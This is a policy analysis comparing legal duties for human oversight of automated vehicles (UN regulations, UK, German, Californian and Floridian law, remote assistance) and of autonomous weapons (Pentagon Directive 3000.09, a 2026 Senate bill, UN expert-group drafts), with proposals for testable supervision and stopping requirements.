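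A separate California law has applied to empty cars since 1 July 2026. Emergency crews standing beside such a car must be able to speak to a remote human operator. If officials send the company an electronic order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. California therefore still requires a remote operator, whose clearest duties are to talk to emergency crews and move cars out of the way rather than to prevent crashes.

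Florida remains permissive. Its statute treats the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator whenever the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is on board, so the operator's duties can fall on software. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe fallback if its system fails, but nobody has to supervise it, even remotely. If a company chooses to use remote human operators, they must be in the United States and hold an American driving licence.

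### Drivers who must keep watching

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. It leaves the driver responsible for controlling the car and entered into force in September 2024, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025). The text on EUR-Lex sets minimum safety requirements that do not depend on any particular technology.

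Under this regulation, the driver must notice and correct any problem immediately, such as the car drifting towards a barrier, whether or not the system gives a warning. The car must check that the driver is paying attention. Under the original text, it must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds, strengthen the warnings if the driver ignores them, and finally stop.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 metres in five seconds. A camera can show that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has realised that the car has failed to detect a stationary lorry. Camera monitoring protects against drivers who text or fall asleep much more than against drivers who look ahead and trust the system.

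### Drivers who may look away

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which the system drives instead of the driver. The system has to manage all situations, including failures, and the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* also describes it as performing the driving task in the driver's place. Inside Global Tech therefore wrongly groups the regulation with the rules for driver assistance. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

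When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a signal that the driver must take over. If the problem is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must give the signal early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must signal as soon as it detects them. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and any film on its built-in screen stops.

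The table shows the sequence for a car that issues the demand at 130 km/h and holds that speed until the safe stop begins.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Alerts the driver and keeps driving | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins its safe stop | 361 metres |
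| 19 seconds | Stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 metres |

The last row follows from the braking rate, which under the regulation should normally be no more than 4 m/s². Braking to a stop at that rate from 130 km/h (v = 36.1 m/s) takes v / 4 = 9 seconds and v² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres, and gentler braking would take longer.

The ten seconds are a minimum, so that the driver is not hurried, and a manufacturer may allow more. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin its safe stop immediately. The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. If it can change lanes by itself, that may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it will stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

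The driver must also remain available. The system issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also monitor signs of alertness, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue the demand. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign of alertness could therefore sleep for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the safe stop begins, while the car travels almost 2 kilometres. That is acceptable only if the car can drive itself for that long.

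### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

UN Regulation 185 will extend this approach beyond lane keeping to any system that does all the driving within a defined operating domain. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The objection period under the United Nations notification runs until the end of January 2027, and a UN official gave that month as the expected date for entry into force in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected it to take about a month.

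The forum adopted the same technical rules under two treaties. Countries that apply the regulation under the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country under the 1998 treaty starts its own process to adopt some or all of the rules. If a country decides it can't do so, it tells the forum why. The June vote therefore did not create a binding rule for American roads.

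The regulation divides automated driving features by whether they need a *fallback user*, a person who must resume control when the system prompts them to. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. A feature without a fallback user must handle the whole trip without a person taking over.

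Checking readiness is harder than checking that someone is awake. Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a test of whether the user has looked at the parts of the scene that matter for driving. Proposed guidance divides these into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, a glance at one zone may be enough. This test comes closer to measuring a driver's understanding than checking for a hand on the wheel does, though a driver can look in a mirror without noticing a motorcycle.

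The drafters have not settled all the details of the safe stop. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE objected to a draft explanation that would have let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard for stopping. SAE proposed that features with and without a fallback user both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The working group dropped a separate explanation of how the two kinds of feature might differ in reaching a safe state, because its experts had not fully explored the question.

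The regulation also relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese official told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. This approach suits a rule that covers both motorway driving systems and driverless taxis, because no single set of tests would fit them all. But an inspector can check Regulation 157's ten seconds with a stopwatch, while judging a safety case requires engineers whom some approval authorities may not have.

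*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The first version does not address remote assistance, which the working group has listed as a later topic. A regulator that adopts the rules will therefore still have to write its own duties for remote staff.

### Britain's user-in-charge

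Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car that is safe only because someone is ready to take over immediately therefore does not qualify. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

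The Act then distinguishes journeys with a *user-in-charge* from those without one. A user-in-charge sits where they can take the controls but doesn't have to watch the road. While the system is driving, this person is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. The company named in the authorisation must answer to the regulator for the car's driving. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators to oversee the vehicles and deal with breakdowns and other problems.

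If a car needs its user-in-charge to take over, its signal must leave enough time for the person to prepare and take control. The car must continue to drive safely and legally during that time, and deal safely with a person who fails to respond. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British technical vocabulary, gives a reason for this flexibility: the time should suit whatever else the person is allowed to do. Someone reading a message can return to driving sooner than someone who has reclined the seat.

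Once the transition period ends, the user-in-charge loses this protection from prosecution, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The car must still protect everyone physically, but a user who is asleep may be held responsible if it has stopped in a bad place.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It also planned to let companies run small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

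### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since July 2021. It requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The vehicles may operate only in areas the authorities have approved.

If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first put itself in a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if that information is sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. When the vehicle signals that it needs switching off, the supervisor must switch it off immediately. After a safe stop, the supervisor must contact any passengers without delay.

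The vehicle must in turn check the supervisor's instructions. If a specified manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and remain in a safe state. It must also go into a safe state if the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it. The supervisor can therefore make a mistake, lose the connection or fail to answer without automatically causing a crash.

The German supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle signals, which makes them realistic for someone who looks after several vehicles. But if the vehicle fails to detect a dangerous situation, it sends no signal and the supervisor has nothing to respond to.

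### Remote driving and remote assistance

In *remote driving*, a person somewhere else steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle drives. The German supervisor gives remote assistance. Under the EUR-Lex text on fully automated vehicles, the remote operator does too, and may confirm a manoeuvre but not drive.

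A communication delay matters to someone driving a car remotely, but hardly at all to someone answering a request from a stationary car. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told US Senator Ed Markey that the typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to its American assistance centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds.

Remote assistance can still cause harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arm was out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The car was driving itself throughout, but it relied on the assistant's wrong answer. A German-style check might not have prevented this, because the path may have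 been clear at that moment, and the rule against passing a stopped school bus exists in case a child runs out. Companies should therefore have to train and test remote assistants even though they never drive the cars.

Markey's inquiry also asked seven companies about their staffing. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants were in the Philippines. If each car needed 90 seconds of help an hour, as the city's vans do, each assistant would have more than 64 minutes of work every hour. Waymo's cars must therefore need less help than the vans, or many of them must be off the road at any given time. The companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes and can judge little about safety from the ratio of staff to cars.

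China's transport ministry requires at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, under trial guidance from December 2023. An inspector can check this by counting, but the ratio doesn't depend on how often the cars need help. The city's 20 vans would need seven officers, each busy with requests about 7% of the time. The ratio would make more sense if the officers had to watch the cars continuously, though each would still have to divide their attention between three screens.

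A remote operator's location affects enforcement as well as delay. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended banning remote driving from abroad until there is an international agreement, because British authorities could not readily prosecute a driver in another country. This argument is weaker for remote assistance, where the law can hold the company responsible, but inspectors still need access to the assistance centre and its records.

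A few rules allow remote driving. Since December 2025, Germany has permitted it in approved areas under a separate five-year trial. Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff could drive a car remotely as a last resort, at low speed. A law that uses only the term "remote operator" could cover both remote driving and remote assistance. It might then impose a remote driver's licensing duties on someone who labels traffic cones, or let someone trained only as an assistant steer a moving car.

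### Who must act, and what happens if nobody does

| Model | Who must act | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver | Immediately, with or without a warning | The car stops if it detects inattention, but may first hit something it has missed |
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, on request | Within at least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | The car stops, in its own lane if necessary |
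| UN Regulation 185, with a fallback user | The fallback user, on request | After the system has checked that the user is ready | The vehicle brings itself to a safe state |
| UN Regulation 185, without a fallback user | Nobody on board | Not applicable | The vehicle brings itself to a safe state |
| UK, with a user-in-charge | The user-in-charge, on request | Enough time to prepare and take control | The car must deal with it safely, but the user loses legal protection |
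| UK, without a user-in-charge | The licensed operator | Depends on the licensing rules | The vehicle must still be safe |
| Germany | The technical supervisor, on a signal | Immediately for switching off; for approvals, once the supervisor can judge the manoeuvre | The vehicle stays in a safe state |
| California, empty car | The company and its remote operator | Two minutes to direct cars away from an emergency | The car must be able to reach a safe fallback |
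| Florida, empty car | Nobody | Not applicable | The vehicle must reach a safe fallback if its system fails |

Regulation 171 is the only one of these models that relies on a person to prevent a crash within seconds and without a signal. This gives its drivers the hardest duty, and they also get the least help from the car because the regulation governs the least capable systems.

### Does a duty to take over ask the impossible?

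Takeover studies give critics good reason to doubt that someone who has been watching a film can understand a motorway scene within ten seconds. Regulators reply that nobody's safety should depend on this understanding, because the car will stop by itself.

The regulators' reply largely holds for problems that the car detects in time, even when the driver is slow to take over. In the experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, the slowest driver took 25.7 seconds. By then, a car travelling at 130 km/h that began its safe stop as soon as Regulation 157 permitted and braked at 4 m/s² would have been stationary for more than six seconds. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, but the car would not have driven on without anyone in control.

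The reply is weaker when the car has to stop in a live lane. A car that can't change lanes by itself may block motorway traffic, and other drivers have to notice it and brake. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring every system approved for high speeds to be able to reach the hard shoulder where there is one. Regulation 157 sets rules for such lane changes but doesn't require every system to be able to make them.

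A driver who responds too quickly can also make things worse. The car is normally still driving competently during the ten seconds, and a startled driver who grabs the wheel may not have checked the mirrors. The readiness check in the new UN regulation is a sensible answer, but a system that resists every hasty takeover would also resist a driver who has seen an oncoming car that the system missed. An Uber test operator once avoided such a car by steering away. The check should therefore apply to handovers that the system requests, but a firm and deliberate movement of the wheel or brake should still work at any time.

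A fallback can help only if the car detects that it needs one. The Uber car in Tempe detected the emergency just over a second before impact, so a ten-second takeover period would have begun far too late. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control, and manufacturers have to prove through testing that it does. A driver who is allowed to look away can't reasonably be the backup for situations the system misses.

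The criticism therefore holds for duties to catch a machine's unannounced errors within seconds, which is what Regulation 171 requires of drivers. Regulators can defend that duty by arguing that the driver is still driving and should never have stopped paying attention. That argument is legally coherent, but it doesn't change how well people monitor machines. A better defence would be evidence that, even counting crashes caused by distraction, drivers with these systems crash less often than drivers without them on the same roads.

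### Duties for the city's vans

The German model fits the vans best, because they drive without anyone on board and signal for help when they get stuck. The city can divide the duties among the van, the remote assistant and the company, giving each only those it can perform.

The van should stop where it blocks as little traffic as possible before it requests help, and stay there until it receives an answer. It should reject any plan that would cause a collision it can detect, and switch to its safe fallback if the link fails during an approved manoeuvre. If it cannot determine whether a rule of the road applies, as with the school bus in Austin, it should send live video from several cameras as well as a yes-or-no question.

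The assistant should have to examine that video and then approve the plan, refuse it or send someone to the van. The licence should not require assistants to "prevent accidents" or "maintain control at all times", because nobody who handles requests from 20 vans could do either, and that wording would mainly let the company blame an employee.

The company should have to keep enough trained assistants on duty to answer 95% of requests correctly within five minutes, as in the city's test. This is better than a fixed ratio because the number of assistants will rise or fall with the number of requests. The company should also answer calls from police officers and firefighters beside a van. Because remote assistance can't move a van with a broken axle, the company should also keep a crew that can reach a stuck van within, say, 30 minutes.

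The delay is no reason to ban assistants abroad, since an extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a five-minute limit. The city should require them to know local road rules and signs, and require the company to let inspectors run surprise drills at the centre, wherever it is. If the company can't arrange that in another country, it should use a centre where it can. Besides the walking-pace limit, remote driving should require separate permission, its own training and one driver per van.

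## Writing the duties for weapons: human judgment, limits on use and the power to stop

A delivery van that gets no answer from its remote centre can park and wait, but a missile in flight can't, and an enemy may be jamming its radio link. Rules for weapons therefore rely less on an operator answering in time and more on what commanders decide before launch and what the weapon does when it can't keep to that decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a 2026 bill from a US Senate committee and the drafts of a UN expert group all take this approach, and none of them requires a person to approve every strike.

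### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive's purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that nobody meant to make. The directive lists human error and failures between people and machines among the possible causes, along with software faults, lost communications and enemy hacking. It therefore treats the operator as a possible source of accidents as well as a safeguard against them. The 2023 revision took account of new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment but left the core of the policy unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

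The central duty is to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The related duties are easier to check. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off. Military lawyers must review whether the weapon can comply with the law of war.

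The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar within 30 minutes, and the drone doesn't find it in that time. The drone may not keep searching without further input from the operator, because the commander's knowledge of the area is now out of date.

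This duty works even when nobody is watching, since a clock or a map can trigger it. But it does not address mistakes made within the limits. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher in the permitted area and at the permitted time, the duty does not require it to stop or check with an operator.

The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not start attacking targets that no operator had selected. This rule is the military counterpart of a car's safe fallback. It is more precise than most of the directive because an engineer can test it by switching off the radio.

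Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

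### Why "judgment" and not "control"

American officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" someone will use the weapon, not manual control of it. Once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to launch, the weapon can operate by itself.

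The American argument at the UN talks relies on the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a weapon recommends. This operator controls every attack but exercises hardly any judgment. A naval officer who checks that a stretch of sea is clear before launching a missile that finds its own target does exercise judgment, but has no control after launch.

These examples show that control can exist without judgment, but not that judgment alone makes a weapon safe. The naval officer's judgment was sound at the moment of launch, but if a ferry sails into the area ten minutes later, someone or something has to be able to stop the missile. The American worry that "control" implies constant steering is reasonable, and a drafter can address it by defining control as the power to limit and stop the weapon. A drafter can use both words, as the UN draft does.

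The word "appropriate" causes more trouble than "judgment". American officials defend it as flexible, because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while the planners of a strike on a fixed radar station may have days. But the directive contains no measure of judgment, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two reviewers could therefore read the rule correctly and still disagree about the same weapon.

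Reviewers could make the standard testable without setting one level for all weapons. They could specify what an operator has to know before approving an attack. They could then run an exercise with wrong targets planted among the weapon's recommendations, as the city can do with its vans. An operator who approves all the wrong targets is not exercising judgment.

### The waiver for urgent military need

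The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an "urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who would normally take part. This is reasonable because an enemy may field a new kind of drone in a few weeks, and a defence that has to go through two rounds of approval may arrive too late for the soldiers who need it. The danger is that a weapon fielded in an emergency stays in service after the emergency has passed, without ever getting the senior review.

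Congress has left the waiver in place but gradually made it more visible through the annual defence acts. The act for 2024 required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that had received a waiver. The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

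Basumallik and colleagues see a gap in that last requirement. The Pentagon has to estimate how long a waiver will last but doesn't have to tell Congress if it extends one. They suggest requiring notice of every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

A stronger rule would make the waiver expire after, say, six months unless the deputy secretary renewed it in writing. The waiver should also cover only the steps that take time, such as a meeting of senior officials, which urgency can justify skipping. Urgency rarely justifies disabling an off switch or deleting the record of what the weapon attacked. If an urgently needed weapon has no link for stopping it, the officials who grant the waiver should at least limit how long and where it may fly.

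### What the Senate committee proposed

Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill for 2027, would write much of the directive into law and spell out what human judgment involves. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the text in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The section's opening policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight.

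The text then lists what a weapon has to make possible.

| Duty | What the weapon must provide | Does the duty depend on the weapon's design? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Operators can supervise it during the mission | Yes |
| Intervention | Commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force at every stage | Yes |
| Manual fail-safe | People can take manual control if the system is degraded, jammed, fed false signals or attacked | Yes |
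| Monitoring data | Operators get enough information on its status and decision logic to understand and control it | No |
| Records | Reviewers can later examine its target selection data, its decision logic and the operators' actions | No |
| Legality | It operates in line with the law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | No |

All six duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable". The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design", which is a serious weakness because it lets designers limit their duties through the same design choices those duties should govern. For example, a manufacturer could leave out the radio link to save weight and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a weapon with no radio.

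Some weapons have to work without a communications link because an enemy can jam it. A better rule would require a means of stopping the weapon unless the manufacturer shows that one is unworkable or would make the weapon more dangerous. Exempted weapons would have to meet tighter limits on time, area and targets.

The manual fail-safe also has a practical problem. A gunner beside a naval gun can take over when its automatic mode fails, but the operator of a distant drone can't take over through a jammed link, so the drone needs a fallback that works by itself. The duty to keep records is the hardest of the six to evade, but for weapons that blow themselves up, it should also require transmitting the data before impact, because otherwise the record is destroyed with the weapon.

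The committee would also require operators to take regular tests in identifying targets, assessing threats and conducting attacks by hand, so that they could still do these tasks when the automation failed. Operators could report doubts about a weapon or its controls without fear of reprisal. Another section of the bill would order a study of whether reliance on AI weakens soldiers' skills and how long soldiers take to recover them. These provisions respond to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

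#### Two levels, ten exemptions and fewer signatures

The text sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to human life if they fail, which is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. The levels are meant to reflect "the appropriate level of human judgment", but neither specifies how much a person has to know or decide. They do determine how much testing a weapon needs, which is a sensible use for them, although few lethal weapons could qualify for Level 1.

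The exemptions are more worrying. The Senate text would exempt ten categories from its duties on human judgment, including supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. Under the directive, many weapons of this kind skip the senior review but must still meet the basic duties on judgment and testing. The Senate text would also exempt them from its duties on supervision, records and testing, leaving only the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Patriot, which does this kind of work, killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The speed of a missile attack is a good reason not to require approval of each shot, but it doesn't justify dropping the duties on records and testing.

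The Senate bill would change who decides, although the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the existing review process. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. The bill gives that task to the under secretary for research and engineering, or to anyone the secretary of defense designates, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Fewer people could block a weapon, and the policy official would lose that power.

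The bill is stricter in another respect. An approval would last three years, and weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under the directive would need a new one. But a "substantially similar variant" would inherit the original's approval, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on whether officials count a major software update as a variant or a new weapon.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could hardly expect the office to do more testing after a cut that large.

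#### The incident repository

The bill would also create a central store of reports on malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, near misses and failures in how operators and machines work together. It would include cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The reporting would follow the aviation safety model, in which investigators look for patterns across many small events.

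This could be the most useful part of the proposal, because lists of accidents leave out successful interventions. A record of wrong selections that operators caught would show how often the human check works. To judge the value of that check, analysts would also need the number of correct selections and how many of them operators wrongly rejected, which the text does not expressly require.

#### Other bills, and the text of December

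The House committee took a lighter approach. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, its version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and let the department decide most of the content. Other drafters could copy one good idea from it, a procedure to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Military orders usually make clear who may start an attack, and they should be just as clear about who may stop it.

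Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering semi-autonomous weapons matters when operators approve strikes reflexively, because a weapon that waits for approval may not count as autonomous.

The Senate committee's text does not directly address the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Section 1647 also states that it should not prevent rapid development in a crisis and that it is temporary until the technology matures, but it sets no date for that. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause of one or two years for any detailed statute, so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

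Negotiators released a combined defence bill on 8 December 2026, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes as a product of its own June bill and the one the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the combined bill is titled, has sections on standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Neither heading shows whether section 1647 was kept. The duties the committee drafted on supervision, intervention and records are therefore best treated as a proposal, since the June vote does not prove that they are law.

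### The UN group's control measures, one by one

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

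The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. These measures are closer to guidance than the strict prohibition is, but they are more concrete than anything in the Pentagon's definition of judgment. The example of a drone that hunts for tanks in a valley shows what each measure would involve.

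#### A responsible chain of command

States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. That assessment must cover the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. For the drone, a commander would have to consider what else in the valley might look like a tank to its sensors, and who might be nearby.

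The draft doesn't specify when the commander has to make this assessment. An assessment made at dawn may be out of date by noon if refugees have started using the road. A military that wants to apply the measure should therefore have the commander record the assessment, the information behind it and the time it expires.

#### Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks

Users must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and the draft names four ways to restrict an operation: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. These limits reinforce one another, as a simple model shows. Let r be the number of civilian vehicles resembling a target that appear per square kilometre per hour, A the area searched, T the time, and q the chance that the drone mistakes such a vehicle for a tank.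 The expected number of wrong attacks, N, is:

N = r × A × T × q

Suppose r is 0.01 and q is 5%. A drone that searches a circle with a radius of 10 km (314 km²) for two hours would be expected to make 0.31 wrong attacks per mission, or about one every three missions. If the commander halves both the radius and the time, the figure falls to 0.04, or about one every 25 missions. The area shrinks to a quarter and the time to a half, so the risk falls to an eighth without any improvement to the drone.

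Restricting target types lowers r and q, because fewer civilian vehicles look like tanks than like lorries. The cap on the number of attacks hardly changes the chance of a first mistake, but it prevents a faulty system from making the same mistake 50 times.

The model assumes that the drone detects every vehicle and that mistakes are independent, neither of which is quite true. A commander also won't know r and q exactly, but anyone who can't estimate them even roughly will find it hard to argue that the weapon's effects were foreseeable, which the draft requires.

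#### No significant change to the mission without a human

Under the draft, the system must not be able to significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, and this expressly includes changes made through real-time machine learning. The drone may fly round a storm to reach the valley, but it may not move on to the next valley if it finds no tanks in the first, or decide from what it has seen that lorries are worth attacking too.

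The word "significantly" is open to dispute. An extra 200 metres of search area is trivial in a desert but not beside a village. The simplest solution is to count any change to the four limits in the previous measure (target types, time, area and number of attacks) as significant, and to let the machine adjust only other settings.

This measure covers changes during a mission. Another part of the draft calls for a new legal review when a weapon changes between missions, such as through a software update that affects how it identifies targets. Neither provision would be effective if a weapon learned between missions without anyone noticing, so a military needs to record which software version the weapon used on each mission.

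#### Timely deactivation

States should ensure that a person can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could choose a self-destruct timer and give nobody the power to call off an attack. The timer limits how long a mistake can last, but it can't respond if a ferry appears, a ceasefire begins or a soldier surrenders.

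What counts as "timely" depends on the weapon. A drone diving at 300 km/h covers 83 metres per second, so an operator who sees the mistake when the drone is 1 km from its target has 12 seconds to understand it, decide and get the command through. At 3 km, the operator would have 36 seconds. Designers can therefore give operators more time to stop an attack by having the weapon signal its choice of target earlier.

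The means of stopping a weapon also has to be safe. If an operator stops a drone to spare people in a market and it falls there, it may kill them. Where possible, the drone should fly to open ground before it destroys itself.

An order that applied all four measures to the drone could be short. It would permit at most two strikes, only on tanks, within 5 km of a given point and between 14:00 and 15:00. It would name the officer who assessed the area and the operator who can stop the attack. If the link failed for 30 seconds, the drone would break off and fly to a specified patch of empty ground. Every item in that order can be checked afterwards, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment".

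### What changed between the drafts

The December draft had a fifth measure, which would keep these weapons inside a defined perimeter and limit their targets to military objects. The draft final report that the chair circulated in July 2026 listed only four measures. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected to removing the restriction on targets.

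The ICRC's argument depends on the difference between objects that are military by nature and objects that become military through their use. A tank, a warship or a military radar is always military equipment. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and a sensor that recognises buses can't detect whether one is. Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature removes most of that problem, and an inspector can check the limit by reading the weapon's target list.

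The law of war already forbids attacks on civilian buses, and bridges and buildings are sometimes lawful targets, so a state that wants to avoid new limits could object to the restriction. But the restriction would still allow attacks on those lawful targets with ordinary weapons. It would only require a person to choose them, which is reasonable when a machine can't detect what makes them lawful.

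The July draft also added four requirements for how the weapons operate: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It calls for tests in realistic and variable environments, while the December version had asked for testing that included realistic simulations. The four requirements directly help human control, because a commander can't set sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict.

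The ICRC also wanted the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that such a weapon could reliably recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, and it expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would eventually get hold of the technology. The ICRC wrote that without this ban and the restriction on targets, the text is much less effective against the specific risks of these weapons. It still urged states to preserve the draft and begin negotiations on it.

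### What states agreed in November 2026

The ICRC hoped that the treaty's Review Conference would authorise negotiations on a binding agreement in 2027. Instead, on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

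Supporters of a treaty want limits in place before the weapons spread. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC made that case in a joint appeal in August, warning that future generations will ask whether leaders acted while they still could. A treaty would also be more durable than national policy. President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but no government can change a treaty by its own order.

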